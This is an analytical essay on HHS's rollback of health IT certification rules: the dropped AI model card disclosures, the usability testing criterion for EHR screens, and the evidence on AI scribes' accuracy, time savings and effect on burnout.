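HHS's main argument was that few people read the model cards. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time and technical background to study such information while caring for patients. In December 2025, HHS added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed an entry. It also knew of no hospital that had removed a bad algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the cards. It concluded that its original belief in their value to hospitals "was incorrect".

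Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but says that they were never the main readers. According to the essay, a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters likewise said the cards were for the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys, which ones it switches on and what to do when one goes wrong. The American Hospital Association also voiced concern about the administration's plans.

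The commenters have the stronger argument. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health information professionals, describes the entries as a way for organizations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, as ONC had recommended. By its own account, HHS had originally expected hospitals to use the information when they decided whether to adopt a tool. A hospital committee that reviewed 20 tools a year might open each card once and not look at it again until the vendor changed something. That would leave little recorded use, but those 20 readings could affect every patient in the hospital.

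HHS did mention administrators, though, so it can't have overlooked these readers entirely. The evidence it wanted was unlikely to become public, because hospitals read the cards inside their own systems, the criterion didn't require anyone to count how often, and hospitals seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product. HHS could have asked vendors for usage figures or surveyed hospital committees before it decided that the cards had failed.

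Researchers also had little time to study the cards. Vendors began deploying them at the beginning of 2025, and HHS published its assessment before the end of the year. In under 12 months, a research team would have needed to find cooperative hospitals, collect cards, track what the committees did with them and get a paper through review. The lack of published studies in December 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the cards were useless.

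Supporters of the model cards could best answer HHS's claim that nobody had opened them by listing hospitals that rejected a tool, or stopped using one, because of something on its card. Even a few cases would be enough. Without them, supporters who say the cards were useful are relying on a sensible account of how they ought to work, as ONC did when it created them.

### The missing $3 billion

When ONC adopted the model card requirement, it predicted large savings. It reasoned that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, which would catch more illness early. It worked through two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, and estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

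In its proposal to end the requirement, HHS said it understood that these benefits "are not being realized". HHS may well be right. The estimate depended on a vendor disclosing a weakness, a committee noticing it, the hospital finding something better, and clinicians acting on the better alerts. The Michigan study gives reasons to doubt several of those steps. For instance, if most warnings concern patients doctors are already treating, a hospital gains less from a more sensitive model than one would expect from the numbers.

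One year is too short to show that a ten-year forecast was wrong. Hospitals don't replace a sepsis tool as soon as they get a document about it, and those with several years left on a contract may not be able to. HHS could fairly have said that it saw no early sign of the savings, but it went further and treated the benefit as absent.

That choice also affected HHS's accounting, which set no costs of deregulation against the $1.53 billion it expected developers to save. HHS did not put a dollar value on benefits and used the developers' savings instead. Leaving out the cost of losing the cards is correct if they did nothing, but it is a serious omission if they produced even a modest part of the $3 billion once estimated for one disease, which is about twice the estimated savings from the entire proposal. The two totals are not directly comparable, since the $3 billion was an upper limit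 over ten years and the $1.53 billion adds up discounted savings indefinitely. Still, HHS replaced an optimistic estimate of the cards' benefits with zero without measuring their actual benefits.

### Burden and uneven coverage

Developers made two complaints about the cards, that they cost too much and that competitors didn't have to produce them. HHS accepted both.

ONC relied largely on developers' accounts of the cost. Developers said the requirements were burdensome and bad for innovation, and ONC similarly argued in its final reasons that compliance discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic. Companies know their own costs best, but they also have an interest in the answer, and HHS did not point to a tool that a vendor had delayed or abandoned because of a model card. ONC's web page *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents lower compliance costs and support for innovation as aims of the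 rule as a whole, so the headline savings don't show how much the model cards cost.

A careful developer should already know most of what goes on a card, because it ought to have records of its training data, its test results and the patients for whom the tool is unsuitable. It takes work to put those records into plain language for every tool and update them with every version, but much of the expense should fall on companies that never kept good records. HHS could also have compromised by cutting the list to the entries that buyers most needed, as it proposed to cut the range of data that predictive tools must be able to use.

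The complaint about competitors is stronger. HTI-1 applied to developers of certified software, but a company that sold a similar sepsis alert directly to hospitals did not have to give them a model card. HHS quoted an April 2025 letter to ONC in which the EHR Association called this arrangement "simply unacceptable" and said that it needed a remedy. A vendor that has to disclose its tool's weaknesses can lose a sale to one that doesn't, and the hospital may end up with the worse product.

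The association's complaint does not establish whether the government should extend the requirement to everyone or abolish it. HHS acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat all similar products alike under a single policy, so ONC could not have extended the requirement to everyone on its own. Congress might have done so, but an agency that wanted equal treatment in 2026 had to remove the requirement.

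It seems reasonable to ask for more disclosure from companies that make the record system than from outside sellers, because they can build their own tools into the screens where clinicians already work. This gives those tools an advantage over any that a hospital has to buy and connect separately. The blank forms for outside tools also reduced the difference in treatment somewhat, because they gave every hospital standard questions to ask any seller.

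The association did not mention the cards in its statement on the final rule. In its letter, it had objected to carrying the burden alone, but a company can do that without opposing disclosure. Larger vendors had already paid to build the cards and might get some value from showing them to cautious customers. Maintaining the cards probably took a larger share of a small vendor's budget.

### Leaving it to other regulators

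Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued in its final reasons that the safety of algorithms should be handled by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and under the federal nondiscrimination rule.

This argument has some merit. Certification staff check whether software has certain functions, and they may not be the right people to judge whether a sepsis model is safe. The FDA has people who assess clinical evidence. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, and it considers the nondiscrimination rule the only federal minimum standard left for those tools. That rule covers unequal treatment, so it may not apply to a sepsis alert that misses two thirds of cases in every group of patients.

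The cards also served a different purpose from FDA review. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product, while a hospital has to decide whether the product suits its own patients, and it needs information for that even when the FDA has authorized the product. In its proposal, HHS said it had worked to align the disclosure requirement with the policies of the FDA and of its own civil rights office. When it wrote HTI-1, HHS evidently thought that all three could operate together.

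Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, a legal commentary, called the requirements narrow but counted them among the only federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI. Both points seem right. The requirements' narrowness supports HHS's case that the cards could not do much about AI in hospitals generally, but the scarcity of other federal guardrails is a reason to be careful about removing them before a replacement exists.

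### The presidential orders

Some reasons for the change were unrelated to the cards' performance. On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI, directing agencies to review their actions under President Biden's revoked AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that were inconsistent with the goal of American "global AI dominance".

HHS noted that it had first proposed the disclosure and risk duties in April 2023, more than six months before President Biden signed the AI order, so the duties can't have originated in that order. But it said that many of its assumptions and objectives had matched the order's stated aim of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and that removing the duties would comply with the new policy.

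According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged in the final rule that transparency has value, and a large majority of commenters wanted to keep the model card requirement, but ONC removed it anyway. On privacy and security, ONC responded to objections by keeping criteria it had planned to delete. These decisions make it harder to believe that better evidence would have persuaded ONC to keep the model cards.

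### What happens to the existing cards

HHS said that it did not expect the proposal as a whole to lead developers to change functions they had already built. This is plausible for the model cards at first, because vendors have already written them, hospitals have access to them, and deleting them would annoy some customers for little gain.

The cards may also become inaccurate. Each card describes one version of a tool, and after 28 December a vendor can retrain its sepsis model without updating the card or reviewing the risks again. The old card could then stay in the software for years with training data and accuracy figures that no longer apply. An outdated card could be worse than none, because people may trust it. A committee that still uses the card will need to check which version of the model it describes and when the vendor last revised it.

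## Testing health records on the clinicians who use them

The safety-enhanced design criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(g)(3), requires developers to design certain functions around the people who will use them, test the finished product on at least ten people, and submit the results for publication. It covers the screen where an AI alert appears, while a model card describes the model behind the alert. It also covers many screens that involve no AI, such as the one a doctor uses to order a painkiller. HHS proposed to delete the criterion. According to Pennic, the final rule "held the line on usability", but it is less clear how much of the testing requirement it kept.

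### Thirty kinds of Tylenol

Ratwani's favorite example is a doctor ordering Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). The order screen can offer 30 versions, "all at a different dose and for different purposes", Ratwani told KFF Health News, although a much simpler list would do.

A doctor who picks the row below the right one may order an adult dose of acetaminophen for a small child. The software has done what the doctor asked, so an ordinary check for bugs would find nothing wrong. Somebody, such as a pharmacist or nurse, usually notices the mistake, but if nobody does, the overdose can destroy the child's liver. Ratwani's field, human factors, starts from the observation that equally careful doctors make many more of these mistakes with some screens than with others.

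### Which functions the criterion covers

In November 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called on HHS to specify how vendors of health software should manage quality and risk, especially usability. ONC responded in 2012 with the first version of safety-enhanced design. As HHS recounted in the Federal Register (2025), ONC picked eight functions that it thought posed the greatest risk of harm to patients. In 2015 ONC proposed a list of 17 functions and settled on 12.

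Some of those have since dropped out. ONC's *Safety enhanced design* (2024) sets out the current list, which comes to nine functions without the expired criterion on clinical decision support:

- ordering medications, laboratory tests and scans (three functions)
- warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies
- patient demographics
- the list of a patient's implanted devices
- reconciliation, which means merging another provider's lists of medications, allergies and problems with one's own
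- electronic prescribing
- decision support, including predictive tools such as sepsis alerts

The patient's allergy list used to have its own entry, but allergies are now covered only through the warnings and reconciliation. The electronic medication administration record, where nurses look up and record each dose they give, is a more surprising omission. It was on the 2012 list but not the 2015 one, even though a nurse at the bedside is often the last person who could stop a wrong dose.

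Safety-enhanced design applies when a developer seeks certification for one of the functions on the list. It is not itself part of the Base EHR, the package that Medicare's definition of certified technology includes. But decision support is both on the list and in the Base EHR, so a vendor that sells complete record systems to hospitals can hardly avoid safety-enhanced design.

### How a developer runs the test

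User-centered design means finding out who will use a product and for what, testing early versions with those people, and changing the design when they get stuck. These tests are called formative. A summative test measures how well people can use the finished version. ONC let developers choose their own design process, as long as they named a published standard or explained why none was practical.

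For the Tylenol screen, a summative test might go like this:

1. The developer writes a task, for example: order 650 mg of acetaminophen by mouth every six hours for an adult with a fever.
2. It recruits at least ten participants and records their occupation, professional experience and familiarity with the product.
3. Each participant attempts the task without coaching. An observer times the attempt and notes wrong turns and errors.
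4. The participant rates the task, typically from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).
5. The developer enters the results in a template from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It reports the rates of success and failure, the time taken and the ratings, and describes the main findings and areas for improvement. It also submits the test scenarios.
6. The certification body reviews the report, which then becomes part of the product's public entry on the Certified Health IT Product List.

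When a vendor seeks a new certification, the program accepts earlier tests of whether some unchanged functions work, but ONC still required new usability results for every function on the list. That requirement is a real burden, particularly for a small company whose order screen has hardly changed.

The criterion has no pass mark. If four of the ten doctors order the wrong Tylenol, the developer has to report a 40% failure rate but can still get its certificate. Developers also write their own test tasks, so one may ask doctors to order a single tablet while another asks for a dose that tapers over ten days. A buyer who compares their success rates could easily prefer the developer with the easier test.

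### What ten people can show

If a fault trips up a share *p* of users, and the participants are typical users who act independently, the probability that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Ten people are the required minimum, and guidance from the same federal institute had recommended at least 15.

| Share of users whom the fault trips up | Chance that a test of 10 reveals it | Chance that a test of 15 reveals it |
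|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 79% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% |
| 1% | 10% | 14% |

Small tests usually reveal a screen that confuses nearly everybody, but they often miss one that causes only occasional slips. Those slips add up because hospitals place so many orders. If a hospital placed 1,000 orders a day through a screen with a 1% slip rate, about ten would be wrong each day, yet nine out of ten small tests of that screen would show no problem.

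A perfect score is also weak evidence. If ten people complete a task without error, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. HHS could have cited this against the criterion, since the test costs money and misses a lot, but it is equally an argument for larger tests.

### Evidence that poor design harms patients

The main studies establish that the problem is real, but they all predate 2025 and are out of date on current products.

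For *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018), Howe and colleagues searched 1.735 million reports of safety events from 2013 to 2016. The reports came from 571 healthcare facilities in Pennsylvania and a large hospital system elsewhere in the mid-Atlantic region. In 557 reports, staff named a record system or its vendor and explicitly suggested that its usability had contributed to possible harm. In most of these cases (468), the patient needed monitoring to rule out harm. Another 80 patients may have suffered temporary harm and seven permanent harm, while two may have needed lifesaving treatment or died. The most common problems were with entering data (152 reports) and alerts (122).

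That is only 0.03% of the reports, which a defender of deregulation could reasonably cite. But the search counted only reports that named the product, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often poorly designed screens cause harm. A nurse who catches a wrong dose is more likely to write "wrong dose ordered" than to name the vendor and criticize its menu.

A second study focused on children, whose doses often depend on weight. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Challenges in Pediatric Settings* (2018), Ratwani, Savage, Will and colleagues reviewed 9,000 reports of medication events from three institutions between 2012 and 2017, selecting reports that were likely to involve the record system. Usability contributed to 3,243 of the events, or 36%, and 609 of those might have harmed the patient. The most common error was a wrong dose. The 36%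 can't be applied to medication errors in general because of this selection, but the study gives a much better idea than the Pennsylvania one of how often design plays a part when reviewers look for it.

The same year, Ratwani and colleagues published an experiment, *A Usability and Safety Analysis of Electronic Health Records*. At each of four sites, 12 to 15 emergency physicians worked through six ordering tasks. Two sites used Epic's software and two used Cerner's (now Oracle Health). For some tasks, the average time differed about ninefold between sites and the number of clicks about eightfold. About half the physicians at one site made an error when prescribing a steroid with a gradually falling dose.

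Sites with the same vendor also differed, which complicates the case for federal testing. Hospitals configure their own order lists. Some of the 30 Tylenol entries may come from the vendor, but others may be there because a hospital's pharmacy loaded every product it stocks and nobody removed the extras. A vendor that tests its standard version before certification will not be testing the hospital's list.

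*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren, Co and colleagues, 2020) examined tests in which 2,314 hospitals entered dangerous orders for simulated patients to see whether their software gave a warning. The average score rose from 54% to 66%. Testing designs on clinicians became a requirement during that period, but the rise can't be attributed to it, because many other requirements were introduced too and the tests measured warnings rather than ease of use. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' ratings of their record systems with scores on the simulated orders at 112 hospitals. Hospitals with better ratings also tended to have better scores, but this is only a correlation, and a well-run hospital might do better on both whatever software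 it bought.

None of these researchers tested whether the federal criterion reduced errors. The evidence that bad screens hurt people is much stronger than the evidence that this rule made screens better.

### Whether vendors did the testing

Many vendors complied poorly with the rule's first version, which is one reason to doubt its effect. In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani, Benda, Hettinger and colleagues (2015) looked for public test reports from the 50 vendors with the most users in the federal incentive program and found them for 41.

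Of those 41 vendors, 14 did not state their design process, although certification required it. Twenty-six tested with fewer than the recommended 15 participants. Only nine used at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds, and two used their own employees. All 41 were certified, so the certification bodies evidently accepted incomplete reports.

The results from 2015 show that a developer's assurance and a certificate were not enough to establish that a proper test had taken place. Outsiders could learn this only because the reports were public. The results don't show how vendors behave today, because ONC tightened the criterion in its 2015 rules, which included the minimum of ten participants.

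### What HHS proposed and what it kept

HHS planned to remove the whole criterion on the day the final rule took effect, and gave several reasons in the Federal Register. Developers had to recruit participants, test them and submit measurements for every function on the list, and HHS said they could instead spend the money on more innovative ways of making their products safe. It said the paperwork had sometimes delayed certification "without added improvements in user-centered design", but didn't describe any cases. It also thought the criterion's impact had declined since its adoption, and said it had seen little use of the published results.

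The point about delay is plausible. A company that tests its designs throughout development may learn little from a formal test at the end. But that test would also be fairly cheap for the company, because it already has the tasks, observers and willing clinicians. The criterion matters most for companies that would not otherwise test at all, and HHS did not estimate how many there are.

HHS's reasoning about two neighboring criteria was weaker. It also wanted to drop the requirement that developers use a recognized quality management system, a documented method for controlling how they build and maintain a product. It cited 26,833 American certificates under ISO 9001, a general quality standard, but those certificates cover every kind of industry and provide very little information about health software. For the criterion on accessibility to people with disabilities, HHS treated the certification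 of all 721 active products as a sign that the industry had readily adopted the practice. But certification to that criterion was compulsory for every product, so the figure doesn't show whether developers adopted the practice readily.

HHS kept a baseline for usability, but according to some accounts of the final rule, developers will now attest to their usability work instead of submitting test results. This is possible but unconfirmed. The final text has a section on safety-enhanced design. Its seven revisions are probably not the same seven as in the proposal, so HHS probably revised at least one criterion it had first planned to delete, and safety-enhanced design could be that criterion. The number of revisions doesn't show which criterion it was or what changed, so a hospital that wants to rely on published results should check the amended wording of 170.315(g)(3) before 28 December.

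### What attestation would change

A false attestation can be expensive for a vendor. In 2017, eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle federal allegations that it had obtained certification dishonestly. According to the Justice Department, the company had programmed its software with only the 16 drug codes needed to pass a test, instead of giving it access to the full set. The company did not admit wrongdoing. The case also shows that a developer can pass a test with a product that would fail a more thorough one.

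The bigger problem for usability is that a true attestation can give a buyer almost no information. A developer could test ten physicians, see four order the wrong drug, change nothing, and still truthfully attest that it had run the test. With the published report, a hospital can see the 40% error rate and ask about it. It can also see who the participants were, which matters to a children's hospital if all ten treated adults.

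HHS is probably right that few people read these reports. They are long, and a busy purchasing committee may not know they exist. But the number of readers doesn't capture all of the reports' value. The 2015 study of 41 vendors used them as HHS intended when it made the results public, and a single research team exposed a fault in the whole program.

Burchell raised the same issue, reading the proposal to mean that companies would still have to test but not report. That matches ONC's June 2025 enforcement discretion notice on real world testing, but for safety-enhanced design, HHS proposed removing both the testing and the reporting requirements.

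The most likely explanation is that two different requirements got mixed up, either in the interview or in the writing. The article's term, "real-world user testing", combines their names. If the reports about attestation are correct, however, Burchell's description will fit the final rule on usability fairly well, even though it didn't fit the proposal.

### Real world testing is something else

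The Cures Act requires developers to have "successfully tested the real world use of the technology for interoperability" in the kind of setting where they sell it. Interoperability here means that systems can exchange health information and use what they receive.

| | Safety-enhanced design | Real world testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can people use the screen without mistakes? | Do certified functions, mainly data exchange, work at customers' sites? |
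| When | Before certification | Every year afterward |
| Method | At least ten people attempt set tasks | The developer chooses measures, often counts of transactions |
| Typical result | Two of ten doctors chose the wrong dose | The system received and processed a given number of patient summaries |
| Source of the duty | An HHS regulation | An act of Congress |

Health record software can exchange data well but display it badly. A hospital might receive a complete and accurate medication list from another hospital, then display it so poorly that the doctor overlooks the patient's blood thinner. Real world testing would still record a successful exchange. The reverse also happens, when a clearly displayed list is missing a drug because the other hospital's system never sent it.

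HHS proposed to cut back the annual plans and reports, much as the June 2025 notice had. Developers still have to test, but it is less certain how much of the paperwork will return in 2027. The amount of paperwork doesn't affect whether anyone observes doctors using the records for tasks such as ordering Tylenol.

### What a screen test can find in an AI tool

Decision support is on the list of covered functions, so safety-enhanced design applies to some AI. A developer might ask ten people to open a sepsis alert, find out why it fired and record a response. The test could reveal that nurses mistake a score of 7 for a low one, or that they close the alert by accident while trying to click another button. Finding these faults matters because an accurate warning doesn't help if the nurse misreads it.

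The test can't show whether the score is right, because participants work on an invented patient and the developer has decided the correct response in advance. Epic's original sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis patients at Michigan, and a test in which ten nurses used its alert without error would not have revealed that.

The gap is wider for AI scribes. The criterion doesn't require developers to test a scribe's screen at all, because drafting a note is not among the nine functions. Such a test could show whether doctors can find the draft, correct it and tell which sentences the software wrote, but not how often the software invents a symptom or leaves one out, because that varies with the patient, the accent and the noise in the room.

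A developer could get somewhat closer by planting an error, such as deleting a penicillin allergy from a draft note. It could then give the note and a recording of the visit to a group of doctors and count how many restore the allergy before they sign. Safety-enhanced design has never required such a test. The result would measure how well doctors check drafts on that screen, but would probably overstate it, since people tend to read more carefully when they know they are being watched than at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

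## How well AI scribes work

Federal certification never tested what AI scribes write, so the evidence comes from hospitals that tried the products and researchers who checked the notes. Scribes save most clinicians a modest amount of time and seem to leave them less exhausted. The scribes' drafts contain enough mistakes that someone has to read each one carefully, and there is very little research on how well clinicians do that.

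### From the conversation to the signed note

The clinician asks the patient's permission and starts a recording, often on a phone. Few patients refuse. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reported that 22 patients declined during a 24-week trial in Wisconsin. But patients may not know everything they are agreeing to. An explainer in POZ warned that vendors may remove identifying details from visit data and then use it to improve their software without telling the patient.

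AI scribes pick up only what people say aloud, so if a doctor feels a lump and doesn't mention it, the software can't include it in the note. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University, told the medical publication Federal Practitioner that such findings are "systematically underrepresented" in AI notes. Some doctors compensate by talking more. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, describes doctors speaking to the patient and the scribe at once. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that her left ankle is swollen, even though she can see it herself.

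A camera may help AI scribes make fewer errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with video got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories. In one of those errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

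(words substituted + words missed + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, reports error rates from 7.4% for general dictation to about 25% in mental health settings, with much higher rates in some emergency and nursing studies. At 7.4%, the transcript of a 2,000-word visit would contain about 148 errors. Most will be harmless, but the rate counts every error equally, and one wrong word can reverse an instruction. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave the example of "do" and "don't" in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*.

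AI scribes can also get drug names wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Those mistakes are easy to spot, but a reader could easily miss one that replaced a drug's name with the similar name of another real drug.

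A transcript also loses the way people speak. A patient in a manic episode may say ordinary things extremely fast, and the words will look normal on the page.

The software also has to work out who said what. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe at the University of California, Davis, that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian test of six products, found that having several speakers in a visit lowered accuracy.

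AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the doctor's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors were mistranslations of what the patient said, and the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of those. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language may have no way to catch these errors, because the note matches the wrong English the doctor heard.

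Next, a language model drafts the note. The note usually has four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes or measures, the clinician's assessment, and the plan. *For the record*, a 2026 review, separates this step from transcription because the model has to select what matters. The model can leave out something important, draw a wrong conclusion, or add something that nobody said. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded that she was a vegetarian. At the Dutch clinic, a patient described having cancer, and the draft cardiology note included advice to continue chemotherapy.

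In the most worrying example, two of three commercial scribes produced notes of phone calls that documented a physical examination, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The scribes had rewritten what patients said about themselves as the clinician's findings. A later doctor would probably trust an examination finding more than a patient's own description, and would have no reason to suspect that nobody had examined the patient.

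The clinician then moves the draft into the EHR. In the Canadian test, doctors could open most of the scribes from within the record system, but little data passed between the two. A note could therefore mention a new penicillin allergy while the list that triggers allergy warnings stays empty until someone updates it. Finally, the clinician corrects and signs the note, taking responsibility for its contents.

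### How much time scribes save

The largest study is the one KFF Health News cited in May. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. The scribes were Abridge, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Ambience. The researchers compared the change in adopters' time with the change among colleagues without a scribe, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a software update.

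The savings below are for every eight hours of scheduled patient care:

| Clinicians with a scribe | Less time writing notes | Less total time in the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 minutes | 13.4 minutes |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 27.3 minutes | 21.3 minutes |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.8 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| Primary care | 26.9 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (could be chance) |

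The average adopter spent about 10% less time on notes and 3% less in the record system overall. Time spent working outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

KFF Health News reported that the heaviest users saved more than half an hour a day after a year. In their main results, Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of 27 minutes for people who used a scribe in at least half of their visits, which only about 32% of adopters did. They also divided users into finer groups and found that savings grew with use, so a saving of more than 30 minutes for the heaviest users is plausible, but the estimates are most reliable for the first five months.

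The figure for heavy users is also a poor guide to how much time other clinicians would save by using a scribe more. Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have one, and those who found it useful presumably kept using it. A surgeon whose notes are already short, for example, won't save 27 minutes by using it more often.

Randomized trials deal with this problem better because chance decides who gets the tool. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at UCLA, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or work as usual for two months from November 2024. Time spent on each note fell 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group, but the 1.7% fall with DAX Copilot could easily have been chance.

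Nabla, an AI scribe, appears to save doctors a small amount of time on notes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, its users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group sped up by 18 seconds without a scribe, so 23 seconds of the drop can be credited to Nabla. Doctors in the Nabla group used it in only 29.5% of visits, so it probably saved more time on the notes it drafted.

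The Wisconsin trial, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025, tested the Abridge scribe on 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to start using it in one of three waves, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the time saved on notes as 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* rounds this up to 30 minutes. Clinicians also worked half an hour less outside scheduled hours when using the scribe, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations.

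These studies mostly compare AI scribes with typing, templates or dictation. Doctors can spend more time on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which physicians using Abridge wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer in the notes section than those with human scribes. Note quality with Abridge was similar for adults but lower for children.

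### Burnout

The effect on exhaustion is probably larger than one would expect from the time savings. In Wisconsin, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, according to Afshar and Baumann. Professional fulfillment, the trial's other main outcome, barely changed. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group for both products, including DAX Copilot, which had not saved a significant amount of time.

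That last result makes sense if the relief comes partly from not having to type during the visit. A doctor who can just listen while someone describes a miscarriage may go home less drained, even if the paperwork takes just as long. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten participants described feeling less mental strain and paying more attention to the patient.

But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who volunteer to try a new tool may rate their week more favorably once they get it. Burnout was also a secondary outcome in the UCLA trial, and the researchers said larger trials would need to confirm the finding.

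Studies without a control group provide even weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 Abridge users in six health systems before and after 30 days of use. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the drop would have happened without the scribe. Harvey (2026) found a reduction in time spent on notes but no significant change in burnout.

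*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled results from several studies, rated the evidence on time savings as low certainty. For burnout, the range of effects that a hospital outside those studies might expect included no effect. A hospital therefore has decent grounds to expect happier clinicians, but should measure the effect on its own staff before relying on it.

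### The Veterans Health Administration comparison

In April 2026, researchers led by Ashok Reddy at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health system for veterans, published the best-known test of note quality. They recorded actors in five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians then wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

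Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. They used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organization and freedom from invented content. Each gets up to five points, for a maximum of 50. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* and epocrates give the scores for three:

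| Simulated visit | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, with masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure follow-up with a nurse | 38.4 | 32.8 |

A score of 20.3 averages about two out of five for each quality, which is very poor. Clinics can be noisy, so results like the one in the back pain case could occur in practice, but that case involved only one recording. The other two gaps, of six or seven points, are probably a better guide to ordinary visits.

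Thoroughness was among the weakest areas, and the researchers were particularly concerned about omissions because they could affect follow-up care. The scoring may understate this problem because thoroughness is only one of the ten qualities and the method gives no extra weight to dangerous omissions. A tidy, readable note that leaves out the patient's chest pain should lose points for usefulness too, but it could still outscore a messy note that includes it.

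The comparison also put the AI scribes at some disadvantage. The clinicians wrote from recordings, away from their usual work, and probably took more care than a doctor with patients waiting. The raters judged the AI drafts before anyone had edited them. But the VHA did not include professional human scribes, who might have done better than the clinicians.

The VHA's contracts are a bigger problem for anyone trying to use the results, because they prevented the researchers from interpreting scores for specific products. A hospital therefore can't find out how its own scribe ranked among the 11. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that quality is "quite variable across vendors", which would mean that the average score describes few of the products well.

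Some comparisons from real clinics favor AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in which assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of five) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by staff of the scribe vendor Suki, found that physicians' notes were only modestly better than the AI notes. Kevin Johnson, who oversees applied informatics at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, told KFF Health News in January 2026 that AI notes were generally at least as good as traditional ones.

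These findings conflict less than they seem to. Busy doctors leave a lot out of their notes, so a scribe that records nearly everything can produce more complete ones in a quiet room. The VHA's test was harder because it used careful human notes for comparison and added noise, masks and accents. Eighteen pairs is also a tiny sample, and Suki has an obvious interest in the result. A good scribe in a quiet room will probably match a rushed doctor, but some products will probably do much worse in difficult conditions.

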